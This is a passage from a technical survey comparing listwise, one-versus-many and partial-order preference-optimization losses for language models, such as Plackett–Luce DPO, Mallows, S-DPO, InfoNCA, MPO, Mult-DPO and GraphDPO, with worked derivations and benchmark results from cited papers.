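In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared it with all-pairs DPO and Plackett–Luce DPO. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a fine-tuned T5 model and trained on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. They also ran a smaller test on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human rankings of three responses to each prompt. The figures are the percentage of outputs that a PaLM 2 judge preferred to the reference text.

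| Model and task | List size | All-pairs DPO | Plackett–Luce DPO | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (770M), summaries | 8 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| T5-large, dialogue | 8 | 44.8 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| T5-XXL (11B), summaries | 8 | 82.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| T5-XXL, dialogue | 8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| T5-large, OpenAssistant | 3 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 27.1 |

The complete-ranking loss did no better than the all-pairs loss in any row. LiPO-λ came first in every row, but some of its leads are within the noise, since the confidence intervals for lists of eight are about one point either way. Human raters gave it clearer support on summaries, where they chose its output as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for all-pairs DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce DPO. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. LiPO-λ was also the only method that kept improving as the lists grew longer.

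ListNet's loss did much worse than any of these on T5-large, at 58.6% for summaries and 28.9% for dialogue. Liu and colleagues suggest that it suits sparse labels, such as clicks on search results, better than a list of plausible responses.

These results are weak evidence against the joint-observation argument, because most of the rankings weren't joint observations. For the lists of eight, a reward model compared the responses two at a time, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. The OpenAssistant rankings came from people, but that test had only 155 prompts, so the two-point gap between the DPO versions is a difference of three prompts.

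### Ranking only the top

A top-$k$ loss keeps the chain of choices but stops after the first $k$, leaving the remaining responses unordered. For the four programs, a top-2 loss keeps the terms for A and B and drops the doubtful one for D against C. This loss fits the annotator's marks exactly, but it still assumes that B beats C, which the unit tests don't support.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, developed top-$k$ losses from ranked choice models, which economists use to describe how people pick several favourites from a set. They tried Plackett–Luce and an alternative in the family that Mallows introduced in 1957. A Mallows model starts from one central ranking $\mu_0$ and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

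$$P(\mu)\propto\phi^{\,d(\mu_0,\mu)},\qquad 0<\phi<1$$

The distance $d$ can be, for example, the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. A small $\phi$ means that annotators nearly always agree with the central ranking. Calculating the chance of choosing a given response usually requires a sum over all possible rankings. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, avoided this sum by using a distance called the reverse major index. Whenever two neighbours in the observed ranking are in the wrong order, this distance increases by the number of responses below the upper one. With four responses, a mistake at the top adds 3 and one at the bottom adds 1.

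Under this distance, the chance of choosing a response depends only on how many of the available responses rank above it. With $\phi=0.5$ and four programs, the chances from best to worst are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. In any single pair, the better response wins with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, or 67%. These probabilities stay the same whether the best program is far better than the second or barely better. Plackett–Luce would give different probabilities in the two cases because it uses the sizes of the gaps.

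For A ≻ B with C and D unordered below them, the resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\phi(x)\,\big[\,3\,\sigma(s_B-s_A)+\sigma(s_C-s_B)+\sigma(s_D-s_B)\,\big]$$

Each $\sigma$ is a smooth version of an indicator that is 1 if the model orders the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. The factor $-\log\phi(x)$ gives more weight to prompts on which preferences seem clear, and Tang and Feng approximate it from the entropy of the model's predictions. No single pair can contribute more than its weight, however wrong the model is about it.

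Tang and Feng trained Llama 3 8B on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to rank the responses. They tested it on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. The figures are win rates, with those in the first column corrected for answer length.

| Loss | Labels used | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
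|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | one pair | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO | all pairs from the top 2 | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| Plackett–Luce | best only | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Plackett–Luce | top 2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows | one pair | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows | best of 5 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows | top 2 of 5 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| Mallows | complete ranking of 5 | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

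The comparison between all-pairs DPO and the Plackett–Luce top-2 loss is the strongest support for the listwise case. Both use the same ranking information, but the model trained with the Plackett–Luce loss scored 6.2 points higher on Arena-Hard and 7.1 points higher on the length-controlled measure. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' near-tie. Part of the gap could come from how the training handled the pairs, since InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when its pairs were shuffled into one dataset.

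The other rows give less reason to learn a long ranking. Under Plackett–Luce, adding second place to the label made almost no difference. Under Mallows, a complete ranking of five did about as well as the best response alone, and the top two did better on both AlpacaEval measures. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places add noise because they are harder to judge. The choice of probability model mattered at least as much as how much of the ranking was used, since Mallows with a single pair beat the Plackett–Luce top-2 loss on the two measures that don't correct for length.

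Response length probably accounts for much of the Mallows result. The top-2 loss beat DPO by 12.8 points on plain AlpacaEval but by only 0.7 on the length-controlled version. On Gemma 2 9B, it led by 3.7 points on the plain version but trailed by 2.4 on the length-controlled one.

### Rankings without a chain of choices

In the most direct recent comparison, the complete-ranking loss did slightly better than the pairwise loss. Haldar and colleagues trained three models separately with pairwise DPO and with Plackett–Luce DPO, the complete-ranking loss, for the same number of steps. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, to measure how well each model's probabilities reproduced the target order. The ranking loss raised the correlation from 0.100 to 0.113 on Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 0.042 to 0.047 on a second model, and from 0.448 to 0.453 on a third.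 Training for equal steps may have given the ranking loss an advantage, because a batch of rankings contains more responses than a batch of the same number of pairs.

Their own method, f-RPO, made a bigger difference. It treats training as separating two distributions, one made mostly of high-ranked responses and one made mostly of low-ranked ones. Its total-variation version raised the correlation on Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.149. The table shows how often a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the same model before training.

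| Model | Plackett–Luce DPO | Mallows | f-RPO, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.5 | 58.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 51.3 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3B | 68.9 | 83.2 | 94.8 |
| Llama 8B | 48.6 | 50.8 | 55.3 |

Haldar and colleagues kept only lists of five in which the reward model clearly separated each response from the next, so the data suited ranking losses unusually well. Even so, Plackett–Luce DPO came last on all four models.

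f-RPO uses the ranking in a very different way. With the weights that Haldar and colleagues chose, the total-variation loss for A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C works out as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac12\big[\,0.50\,\sigma(s_A)+0.25\,\sigma(s_B)-0.11\,\sigma(s_D)-0.64\,\sigma(s_C)\,\big]$$

The loss weights each response by its position in the ranking, and each term otherwise depends only on that response's score. It doesn't model the ranking as a sequence of choices or compare scores directly. Its success is a reason to collect rankings, but it doesn't support the claim that a model learns best by treating a ranking as one joint Plackett–Luce observation.

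## The case for one preferred response against several dispreferred ones

A developer can keep the first stage of the complete-ranking loss and drop the rest. This leaves the one-versus-many softmax loss, which for the four programs is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}$$

This loss uses all four programs, but the developer only needs to know that A is the best. A is the best by both the annotator's marks and the unit tests, although the two differ on whether B beats C. Choosing the best response also takes less work than ranking them all. If a verifier passes exactly one response, its output can be used directly as the label.

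A label that identifies only the best response carries less information than a complete ranking. Suppose four responses are equally good and annotators choose among them as Plackett–Luce predicts. A developer then needs about 2.6 times as many best-only labels as complete rankings to estimate the gaps between scores with the same precision. Each best-only label still provides as much information as 1.5 comparisons of random pairs.

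### Why the order of the rest drops out

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, derived the loss for recommender systems and called it S-DPO. Their language model reads the names of films, books or artists that a user has chosen and predicts the next one. The data show which item the user chose next but don't rank the items used as alternatives.

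Plackett–Luce assigns probabilities to complete rankings, so Chen, Tan and colleagues added up the probabilities of every ranking that puts the chosen item first. For the programs, six of the 24 rankings start with A. With scores of 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for D and −1 for C, their probabilities are:

| Order below A | Probability of this order among B, C and D | Probability of the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
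| B, D, C | 0.486 | 0.313 |
| B, C, D | 0.179 | 0.115 |
| D, B, C | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| D, C, B | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| C, B, D | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| C, D, B | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Total | 1 | 0.644 |

Each entry in the last column is 0.644, the softmax share of A, times the entry beside it. The six orders cover every possibility for B, C and D, so the middle column must sum to one, whatever their scores are. In general, for a preferred response $w$,

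$$\sum_{\text{rankings with }w\text{ first}}P(\text{ranking})=\frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\times\underbrace{\sum_{\text{orders of the rest}}P(\text{order})}_{=\,1}$$

Taking the negative log, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_w}$, gives

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\,s_{l_i}-s_w}\Big)$$

where $l_1,\dots,l_n$ are the dispreferred responses.

The loss therefore allows every order among B, C and D rather than assuming they are tied. The sum over these orders simplifies to a single term because there is only one preferred response. *Mult-DPO* shows that with $k$ unordered preferred responses, the same sum has $k!$ terms.

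Near-copies are still a problem, as with the complete-ranking loss. Ten copies of program D have the same effect on the loss as one copy with a score $\log 10\approx2.3$ higher. A developer who samples many responses from one model should therefore remove duplicates first.

### Between the hardest pair and the sum of the pairs

Write $d_i=s_{l_i}-s_w$ for the amount by which a dispreferred response outscores the preferred one, and $\ell_i=\log(1+e^{d_i})$ for the DPO loss on that pair. The one-versus-many softmax loss always satisfies

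$$\max_i \ell_i\;\le\;\mathcal{L}\;\le\;\sum_i \ell_i$$

For the lower bound, note that $1+\sum_i e^{d_i}$ contains the term for the hardest pair plus other positive terms. For the upper bound, multiply out the product

$$\prod_i(1+e^{d_i})=1+\sum_i e^{d_i}+\text{products of two or more of the }e^{d_i}$$

The extra products are all positive, so the right-hand side is at least $1+\sum_i e^{d_i}$, and taking logs gives the result. Titsias (2016) proved this upper bound in *One-vs-Each Approximation to Softmax for Scalable Estimation of Probabilities* for classifiers with thousands of categories, where computing the full softmax is slow.

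Replacing every $e^{d_i}$ with the largest one gives another upper bound, $\mathcal{L}\le\max_i\ell_i+\log n$. With three dispreferred responses, the loss is at most about 1.10 above the hardest pair's loss.

The table gives the losses for four sets of scores, listed in the order A, B, D, C.

| Loss | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 2, 1, 3, −1 | 0, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 5.01 |
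| A against D | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 5.01 |
| A against C | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.01 |
| Hardest pair | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 5.01 |
| One-versus-many softmax | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.42 | 6.10 |
| Sum of the three pairs | 2.08 | 0.49 | 1.68 | 15.02 |

When A is ahead of the other three programs, as in the second column, the softmax loss is close to the sum. When only D is ahead of A, the softmax loss is close to the loss on that pair. In the last column all three programs are far ahead of A, and the sum counts this failure three times while the softmax loss counts it roughly once.

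This doesn't make the softmax loss more correct than the sum of pairwise losses. Suppose 100 annotators each pick the best program, and 60 choose A, 20 choose B, 10 choose C and 10 choose D. If training can set the four scores freely, the softmax loss fits these shares exactly. Titsias proved that summing the losses on the winner–loser pairs gives the same scores in this case. A neural network can't set every score freely because all prompts share its parameters, so the two losses can lead to different models. In a small classification example with linear scores, Titsias found that the fitted parameters were very close but not identical.

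### Random catalogue items and samples from a good model

The same formula is common in contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell real matches from unrelated examples. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced a version called InfoNCE. For each context $x$, they take one sample from the distribution of things that really occur with it, $p(y\mid x)$, and $N-1$ samples from a background distribution $p(y)$. The model has to pick out the real match, and the loss is the negative log of that sample's softmax share. At the optimum,

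$$e^{s(x,y)}\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

This ratio doesn't depend on the number of background samples. It resembles DPO's implicit reward, which is also the log of a ratio between two distributions.

Recommender systems use a closely related method, sampled softmax. A catalogue may contain thousands of items, so the system compares the chosen item with a few random ones instead of all the others. Chen, Tan and colleagues point out that S-DPO is the sampled softmax loss with the implicit reward as the score.

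The learned scores depend on where the dispreferred examples come from. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sampling conditions in contrastive learning, defines InfoNCE with negatives drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In the three datasets that Chen, Tan and colleagues used, the average user had interacted with about 6% of the films, 1% of the artists or 1% of the books, depending on the dataset, so a random item is very unlikely to suit the user as well as the one they chose. But Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* that adding many random items can include some the user would have liked. Their method requires a smaller margin between the chosen item and a negative when a conventional recommender is less sure that the user would reject the negative.

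Samples from a good language model are much more likely to be good than random catalogue items are. If a model answers a kind of prompt well 70% of the time, and three fresh samples from it are added to one good response, the chance that at least one of the three is also good is $1-0.3^3$, or about 97%. For three random items from a catalogue in which the user would like 1%, the chance is about 3%.

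*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from UltraFeedback in which the prompt asks whether a description of a busy crosswalk implies that police had blocked it off. Both responses answer that it's not possible to tell, but the preferred one scored 8 and the dispreferred one 7.5.

Under Plackett–Luce, a dispreferred response can still be good, because the model treats the label only as a choice among the responses. If many annotators chose among equally good responses, the fitted scores would be equal. But most preference datasets have only one label per prompt, so training favours whichever response happened to win.

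### Averaging the dispreferred responses

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, compare the preferred response with the average of the others. Their loss, DMPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(s_w-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{l_i}\Big)$$

Averaging the dispreferred scores can hide a serious mistake, such as a dispreferred program scoring above the preferred one. If A scores 2 and the dispreferred programs B, C and D score 1, −1 and 3, the dispreferred average is 1 and the loss is only 0.31, even though D scores above A. If training then lowers C's score to −10, the loss falls to 0.02 and D still scores above A. Because $\log(1+e^t)$ is convex, the DMPO loss never exceeds the mean of the pair losses. The softmax loss is at least as large as every pair loss, so the DMPO loss never exceeds it either.

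DMPO effectively assumes that the dispreferred responses are interchangeable, so progress on one can make up for a failure on another. This is more reasonable for the data that Bai and colleagues used, where the user had rated the dispreferred items 3 or lower out of 5, than for samples of mixed quality. They found that the benefit of adding more dispreferred items levelled off at three to five items.

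*Mult-DPO* criticises the average as an ad hoc choice that doesn't follow from any probability model of rankings. It also compares S-DPO with DMPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scoring each by the DCG of its first five recommendations as a percentage of the best possible. S-DPO beat DMPO by 11.8 to 9.3 on books, 6.3 to 5.6 on films and 10.4 to 9.8 on conversations from Reddit. The standard errors were between 0.2 and 0.35 points, so only the gap on books is large relative to the error.

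### Using numerical rewards

Chen, He and colleagues start from InfoNCE instead of a model of how annotators choose. Suppose one of $K$ responses comes from the ideal model, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\alpha}$, and the other $K-1$ come from the reference model itself. Given the rewards $r_i$, how likely is it that response $i$ is the one from the ideal model? By Bayes' rule, the answer is proportional to the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, which is $e^{r_i/\alpha}/Z(x)$. The $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving

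$$q_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much a higher reward counts. With $\alpha=1$, the annotator's marks of 5, 4, 2 and 2 give weights of 0.68 for A, 0.25 for B, and 0.03 each for C and D, so B gets some credit for being nearly right. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, A gets all the weight and the loss becomes the one-versus-many softmax loss. Responses that tie for first place get equal weight, so the developer doesn't have to break the tie.

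InfoNCA assumes that the responses are independent samples from the reference model and that the gaps between their rewards are meaningful, but it doesn't assume that the lower-scored responses are bad. The experiments don't satisfy the sampling assumption, because UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of different models. They also barely use the gaps, because with the default $\alpha$ of 0.01 and scores out of 10, even a half-point lead gives the top response practically all the weight.

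A companion loss, NCA, judges each response separately. For each one, the model has to guess whether it came from the ideal model or the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[q_i\log\sigma(s_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-s_i)\Big]$$

The first term raises the scores of good responses and the second lowers every score. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, the two terms together push each score in the same direction as InfoNCA does. The methods differ later because the InfoNCA loss, like DPO's, can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely. In NCA, a preferred response with all the weight has a definite best score, $\log K$, which is positive, so the loss favours making that response more probable than it was under the reference model. NCA treats the dispreferred responses as ordinary samples from the reference model, and each one's term is independent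 of the others' scores.

Chen, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback's groups of four responses. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten. The other two columns give win rates, the last from a human evaluation.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate against single-pair DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against a random other | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
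| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

The closest comparison between the softmax loss and separate pairs is between InfoNCA and DPO trained on pairs of the best response with each of the others. InfoNCA did better on both automatic benchmarks but slightly worse in the human evaluation. Chen, He and colleagues prove that their methods reach the ideal model given unlimited data and model capacity. They attribute their methods' advantage to this guarantee, which they say combinations of DPO pairs lack. Titsias's result weakens that explanation for the winner–loser pairs, because their loss has the same optimum as the softmax loss when each response's score can vary freely.

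NCA had a clearer advantage on reasoning tasks, where Chen, He and colleagues trained on pairs. An 8×7B Mixtral model averaged 56.3 on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding before preference training. NCA raised this to 57.9, while DPO lowered it to 50.1.

### Choosing harder dispreferred examples

If random examples are too easy and the model's own samples may be too good, a developer can choose the dispreferred set deliberately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for models that answer questions about images in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*. They keep the response fixed and vary the image, using the same softmax formula to train the model to give a correct description a higher probability with its own image than with any of three others.

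The likelihood argument behind S-DPO only partly applies here. In DPO, $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because every response has the same prompt. In this case the image is part of the prompt, so each image has its own $Z$ and the terms don't cancel.

The gradient of the loss gives more weight to images that are harder for the model to reject. Ideally, training would draw images in proportion to that weight from a very large pool, but this would be too slow. Importance sampling draws them from a distribution that is easier to sample from, then corrects for the difference by dividing each image's weight by its probability of being drawn.

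In practice, Li and colleagues select the three images greedily from COCO, a large photo collection. Their score favours images that differ from the correct one in ways that a small auxiliary network reconstructs poorly, and a further term favours images unlike those already selected. Greedy selection doesn't provide the sampling probability that the correction needs, so the procedure is closer to picking hard, varied examples than to strict importance sampling.

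Selecting the images seems to help. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the average improvement over the untuned model across five benchmarks was 30.1% with selected images, compared with 22.2% with three random images and 21.1% with ordinary DPO on text alone. The method assumes that the correct description fits the selected images less well. That assumption is easier to defend for photos of different scenes than for several answers to the same question.

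## The case for keeping only the order that the labels support

The one-versus-many softmax loss allows only one preferred response. If two of the four programs had been correct, the developer would have had to leave out one of them or treat it as dispreferred.

Few kinds of label rank every pair. Suppose a verifier checks eight answers to a maths problem and four pass. Each passing answer then ranks above each failing one, which orders 16 of the 28 pairs. The complete-ranking loss needs all 28, so the developer would have to make up an order for the other 12. Ratings leave fewer pairs unordered, but if an annotator gives eight answers whole marks from 1 to 5, at least three pairs tie. Criteria can also conflict, as UltraFeedback's four can, and *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) points out that a single better-or-worse label then discards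 the trade-off between them.

Ranking correct answers that the labels don't order teaches the model to favour one over another arbitrarily. Liu, Sun and colleagues argue in *Beyond Pairs* (2026) that this does the most damage on hard problems, where correct answers can reach the same result by very different methods.

Four losses use only the order that the labels support. MPO compares two sets of responses, Mult-DPO handles sets and ranked layers, and GraphDPO and POLPO can use any partial order.

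### Two preferred responses against two dispreferred

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO; Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) splits each group of responses into two sets at the group's mean score. The annotator's marks of 5, 4, 2 and 2 average 3.25, so A and B become preferred and C and D dispreferred. This leaves four comparisons, A ≻ C, A ≻ D, B ≻ C and B ≻ D, with no order inside either set.

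The Plackett–Luce model gives an exact probability that all four comparisons hold. Write $w_i=e^{s_i}$ for the exponentiated score of a response and $W$ for the sum over the whole group. Either A comes first and B second, or the other way round:

$$P=\frac{w_A}{W}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_C+w_D}+\frac{w_B}{W}\cdot\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_C+w_D}$$

The total doesn't depend on the order of C and D, just as the one-versus-many loss didn't. When all four scores are equal, each product is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac13$, so the total is 1/6. This matches a direct count, since four of the 24 rankings put A and B in the top two places.

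The table compares this probability with the probabilities used in the other losses, for three sets of scores listed in the order A, B, C, D. Each loss is the negative log of its probability, except that GraphDPO averages its terms, as the all-pairs loss often does.

| Loss | Probability | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLPO (exact) | the formula above | 1/6 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
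| Mult-DPO | $2\,w_Aw_B/W^2$ | 1/8 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| GraphDPO | $\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_C+w_D}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_C+w_D}$ | 1/9 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| All pairs | product of the four pair probabilities | 1/16 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| MPO | $(w_A+w_B)/W$ | 1/2 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

MPO's probability is higher than the exact one because it describes an easier event. Mult-DPO, GraphDPO and the all-pairs loss approximate the probability of the event in the label, and all three underestimate it.

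### MPO needs only one strong response

Imagine picking one response from the whole group, with probability proportional to its exponentiated score. MPO's loss is the negative log of the chance that this response is a preferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{preferred}}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in\text{all}}e^{s_j}}$$

This loss reduces to the one-versus-many softmax loss when there is one preferred response, and to DPO when there is also only one dispreferred response. Under the Plackett–Luce model, minimizing it maximizes the probability that some preferred response ranks first. Half of the 24 possible rankings meet that condition, including A ≻ C ≻ D ≻ B, in which B, a preferred program, ranks below both dispreferred ones.

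One high-scoring preferred response can therefore keep the loss low for the whole set. In the last column of the table, A's score of 4 raises the probability to 0.97, even though B scores the same as C and D. If B's score fell to −5, the probability would still be 0.96. MPO adds no unsupported order, but it loses part of the order that the labels support. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants the model to have one good answer to each prompt and doesn't mind which.

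Gupta and colleagues also propose a weighted version, which adds to each response's score a multiple of its distance from the mean mark. A is 1.75 above the mean and B is 0.75 above it. With a multiplier of 1, A supplies 73% of the preferred total when the model scores the two programs equally, so A can satisfy the loss alone even more easily.

### Mult-DPO draws with replacement

*Mult-DPO* keeps the requirement that every preferred response should win, but replaces the ranking with a simpler process. If there are $k$ preferred responses, draw $k$ times from the whole group, each time choosing response $i$ with probability $p_i=w_i/W$. The surrogate is the probability of drawing each preferred response exactly once, in any order:

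$$P_{\text{MN}}=k!\prod_{i\in\text{preferred}}\frac{w_i}{W},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}}=-\sum_{i\in\text{preferred}}s_i+k\log\sum_{j\in\text{all}}e^{s_j}$$

The loss omits the constant $-\log k!$, which has no effect on training. With equal scores, two draws from four programs have 16 equally likely results. Two of these contain both preferred programs (A then B, and B then A), so the probability of drawing both is 1/8. Four of the 16 results are repeats, such as A twice, which cannot occur in a ranking. Excluding them would give the exact probability, 2/12.

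In a real ranking, each chosen response leaves the pool, so the denominator shrinks from one choice to the next. Mult-DPO keeps the full $W$ throughout. Its probability is therefore never above the exact one, and minimising its loss (with the constant restored) minimises an upper bound on the exact loss. *Mult-DPO* also limits the size of the error. Let $U$ be the total exponentiated score of the preferred responses and $V$ that of the dispreferred ones. While preferred responses remain to be chosen, the exact denominator always exceeds $V$, so each choice after the first adds an error factor of at most $W/V=1+U/V$:

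$$1\;\le\;\frac{P_{\text{exact}}}{P_{\text{MN}}}\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac{U}{V}\Big)^{k-1}$$

With equal scores, the true ratio in the example is 4/3 and the upper bound is 2. When A and B both score 2, the true ratio is 1.79 and the bound is 8.4, so the bound loosens as training succeeds. *Mult-DPO* suggests choosing harder negatives, which increase $V$ and tighten the bound.

The more serious difference from the exact likelihood concerns the preferred responses themselves. For a preferred response $i$, the derivative of the loss is

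$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}}}{\partial s_i}=k\,p_i-1$$

This derivative is negative when $p_i$ is below $1/k$ and positive when it is above, so training raises a preferred response's score in the first case and lowers it in the second. The loss approaches its minimum only as every preferred response's share approaches $1/k$, which makes their scores equal. The derivatives for two preferred responses differ by $k(p_i-p_j)$, so if the scores can move freely, each small gradient step narrows the gap between them.

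When A's score rises from 0 to 4, the exact probability doubles from 0.17 to 0.33, because A now almost always beats C and D. Mult-DPO's probability falls from 0.125 to 0.033, because A's share of the total rises to 0.95, past its target of 0.5. The exact probability never falls when a preferred response's score rises, and it can approach 1 for any fixed gap between the scores of A and B.

Mult-DPO treats unordered preferred responses as ties, although the labels may simply not have compared them. Its loss is $k$ times the InfoNCA loss with equal weights on the preferred responses and zero weight on the others. *Mult-DPO* acknowledges that it uses a uniform target and says it works best when the preferred items are interchangeable. Treating items as interchangeable may be reasonable for several films that a user rated 5, but it is less reasonable for A and B, because the annotator gave A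 a higher mark and B crashes on an empty list.

If the marks are reliable, the developer can use Mult-DPO's multi-level form instead. It applies the same loss to each layer in turn, against everything in that layer or below:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{g=1}^{G-1}\Big[-\sum_{i\in L_g}s_i+k_g\log\sum_{j\in L_g\cup\dots\cup L_G}e^{s_j}\Big]$$

Here $L_1$ is the top layer, $L_G$ the bottom layer, and $k_g$ the number of responses in layer $g$. The annotator's marks put a single response in each of the two upper layers, so the surrogate is exact and gives the top-2 Plackett–Luce loss. In any layer with more than one response, the surrogate again pushes the responses' scores towards equality.

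### Is the exact likelihood too expensive?

*Mult-DPO* uses a surrogate because the exact sum has $k!$ terms, which is too many to compute when $k$ is large. An equivalent formula has only $2^k$ terms, but that is still too many for a user who liked 40 films. The surrogate needs one sum over all the candidates. The language model must still score every candidate, but it can process their shared prompt once. In the paper's experiments, training took about as long as with ordinary DPO.

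However, there is a much faster way to compute the exact likelihood of ranked layers. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, start from the description of Plackett–Luce as scores plus independent Gumbel noise. All the preferred responses win if each one's noisy score is above the highest noisy score among the dispreferred responses. Once that highest score is fixed, the preferred responses beat it or fail independently of each other. Averaging over its possible values gives

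$$P_{\text{exact}}=\int_0^1\;\prod_{i\in\text{preferred}}\Big(1-u^{\,w_i/V}\Big)\,du$$

where $u$ is the percentile of the highest dispreferred score, written as a fraction. For two against two with equal scores, $w_i/V=\tfrac12$, and the integral of $(1-\sqrt u)^2$ is $1-\tfrac43+\tfrac12=\tfrac16$. A computer can approximate the integral by adding up many narrow slices. The time needed grows roughly with the cube of the layer's size instead of its factorial.

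Ma and colleagues also tested the bound that Mult-DPO uses, which Hino and colleagues had proposed in 2010. On artificial rankings cut into four layers, the exact likelihood recovered the true scores best in every setting. When there were few items, the bound did worse than even pairwise losses. They then trained small neural networks to choose tags for documents. On a dataset with about 19 correct tags per document, 63.0% of the top five predictions were correct with the exact likelihood, 57.0% with a pairwise logistic loss and 44.9% with the bound. With about five correct tags per document, the pairwise loss did slightly better than the exact likelihood (52.6% against 51.8%), and the bound reached 41.4%.

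These networks were far smaller than language models, and a document can have many more correct tags than a prompt has sampled responses. But the exact sum takes little compute for small groups. With eight responses, at least one of them dispreferred, $2^k$ is at most 128, so the computation is negligible compared with running the model.

### GraphDPO gives each winner its own softmax

Liu, Sun and colleagues treat the labels as a graph, with an arrow from each response to every response that it beats. In GraphDPO, each response with at least one arrow gets a one-versus-many softmax loss against the responses it beats:

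$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j:\,i\succ j}e^{s_j}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{GraphDPO}}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\ell_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that beat at least one other. For a complete ranking, this loss averages the terms that the complete-ranking loss sums. When A and B are both preferred to C and D, each is compared with C and D but not with the other. Raising A's score therefore doesn't make B's term worse, and the loss doesn't push A and B towards equal scores.

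If the responses form ranked layers, the time needed to compute the loss is linear in the size of the group. Every response in a layer beats the same lower responses, so the computer can add up the exponentiated scores from the bottom layer upwards and reuse the running total. For a general partial order, the time depends on the number of arrows, which is at most $K(K-1)/2$.

GraphDPO's terms don't usually multiply to a joint probability, because the events they describe aren't independent. With equal scores, A and B each have a 1/3 chance of beating both C and D. If A has beaten them both, C and D probably drew low noise, which raises B's chance to 1/2. The joint probability is therefore $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac16$. GraphDPO's product is $\tfrac13\times\tfrac13=\tfrac19$, as if the noise for C and D were drawn again for B. The all-pairs loss also treats A's win over C as independent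 of its win over D, so it gives $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$ instead of 1/3 for each preferred program, and 1/16 overall.

For this reason, Liu, Sun and colleagues call their objective a surrogate and don't claim that it is a joint likelihood for every partial order. The gap between GraphDPO's product and the exact probability narrows as the preferred responses score further above the others. With scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0, the product is 0.62 and the exact probability is 0.69.

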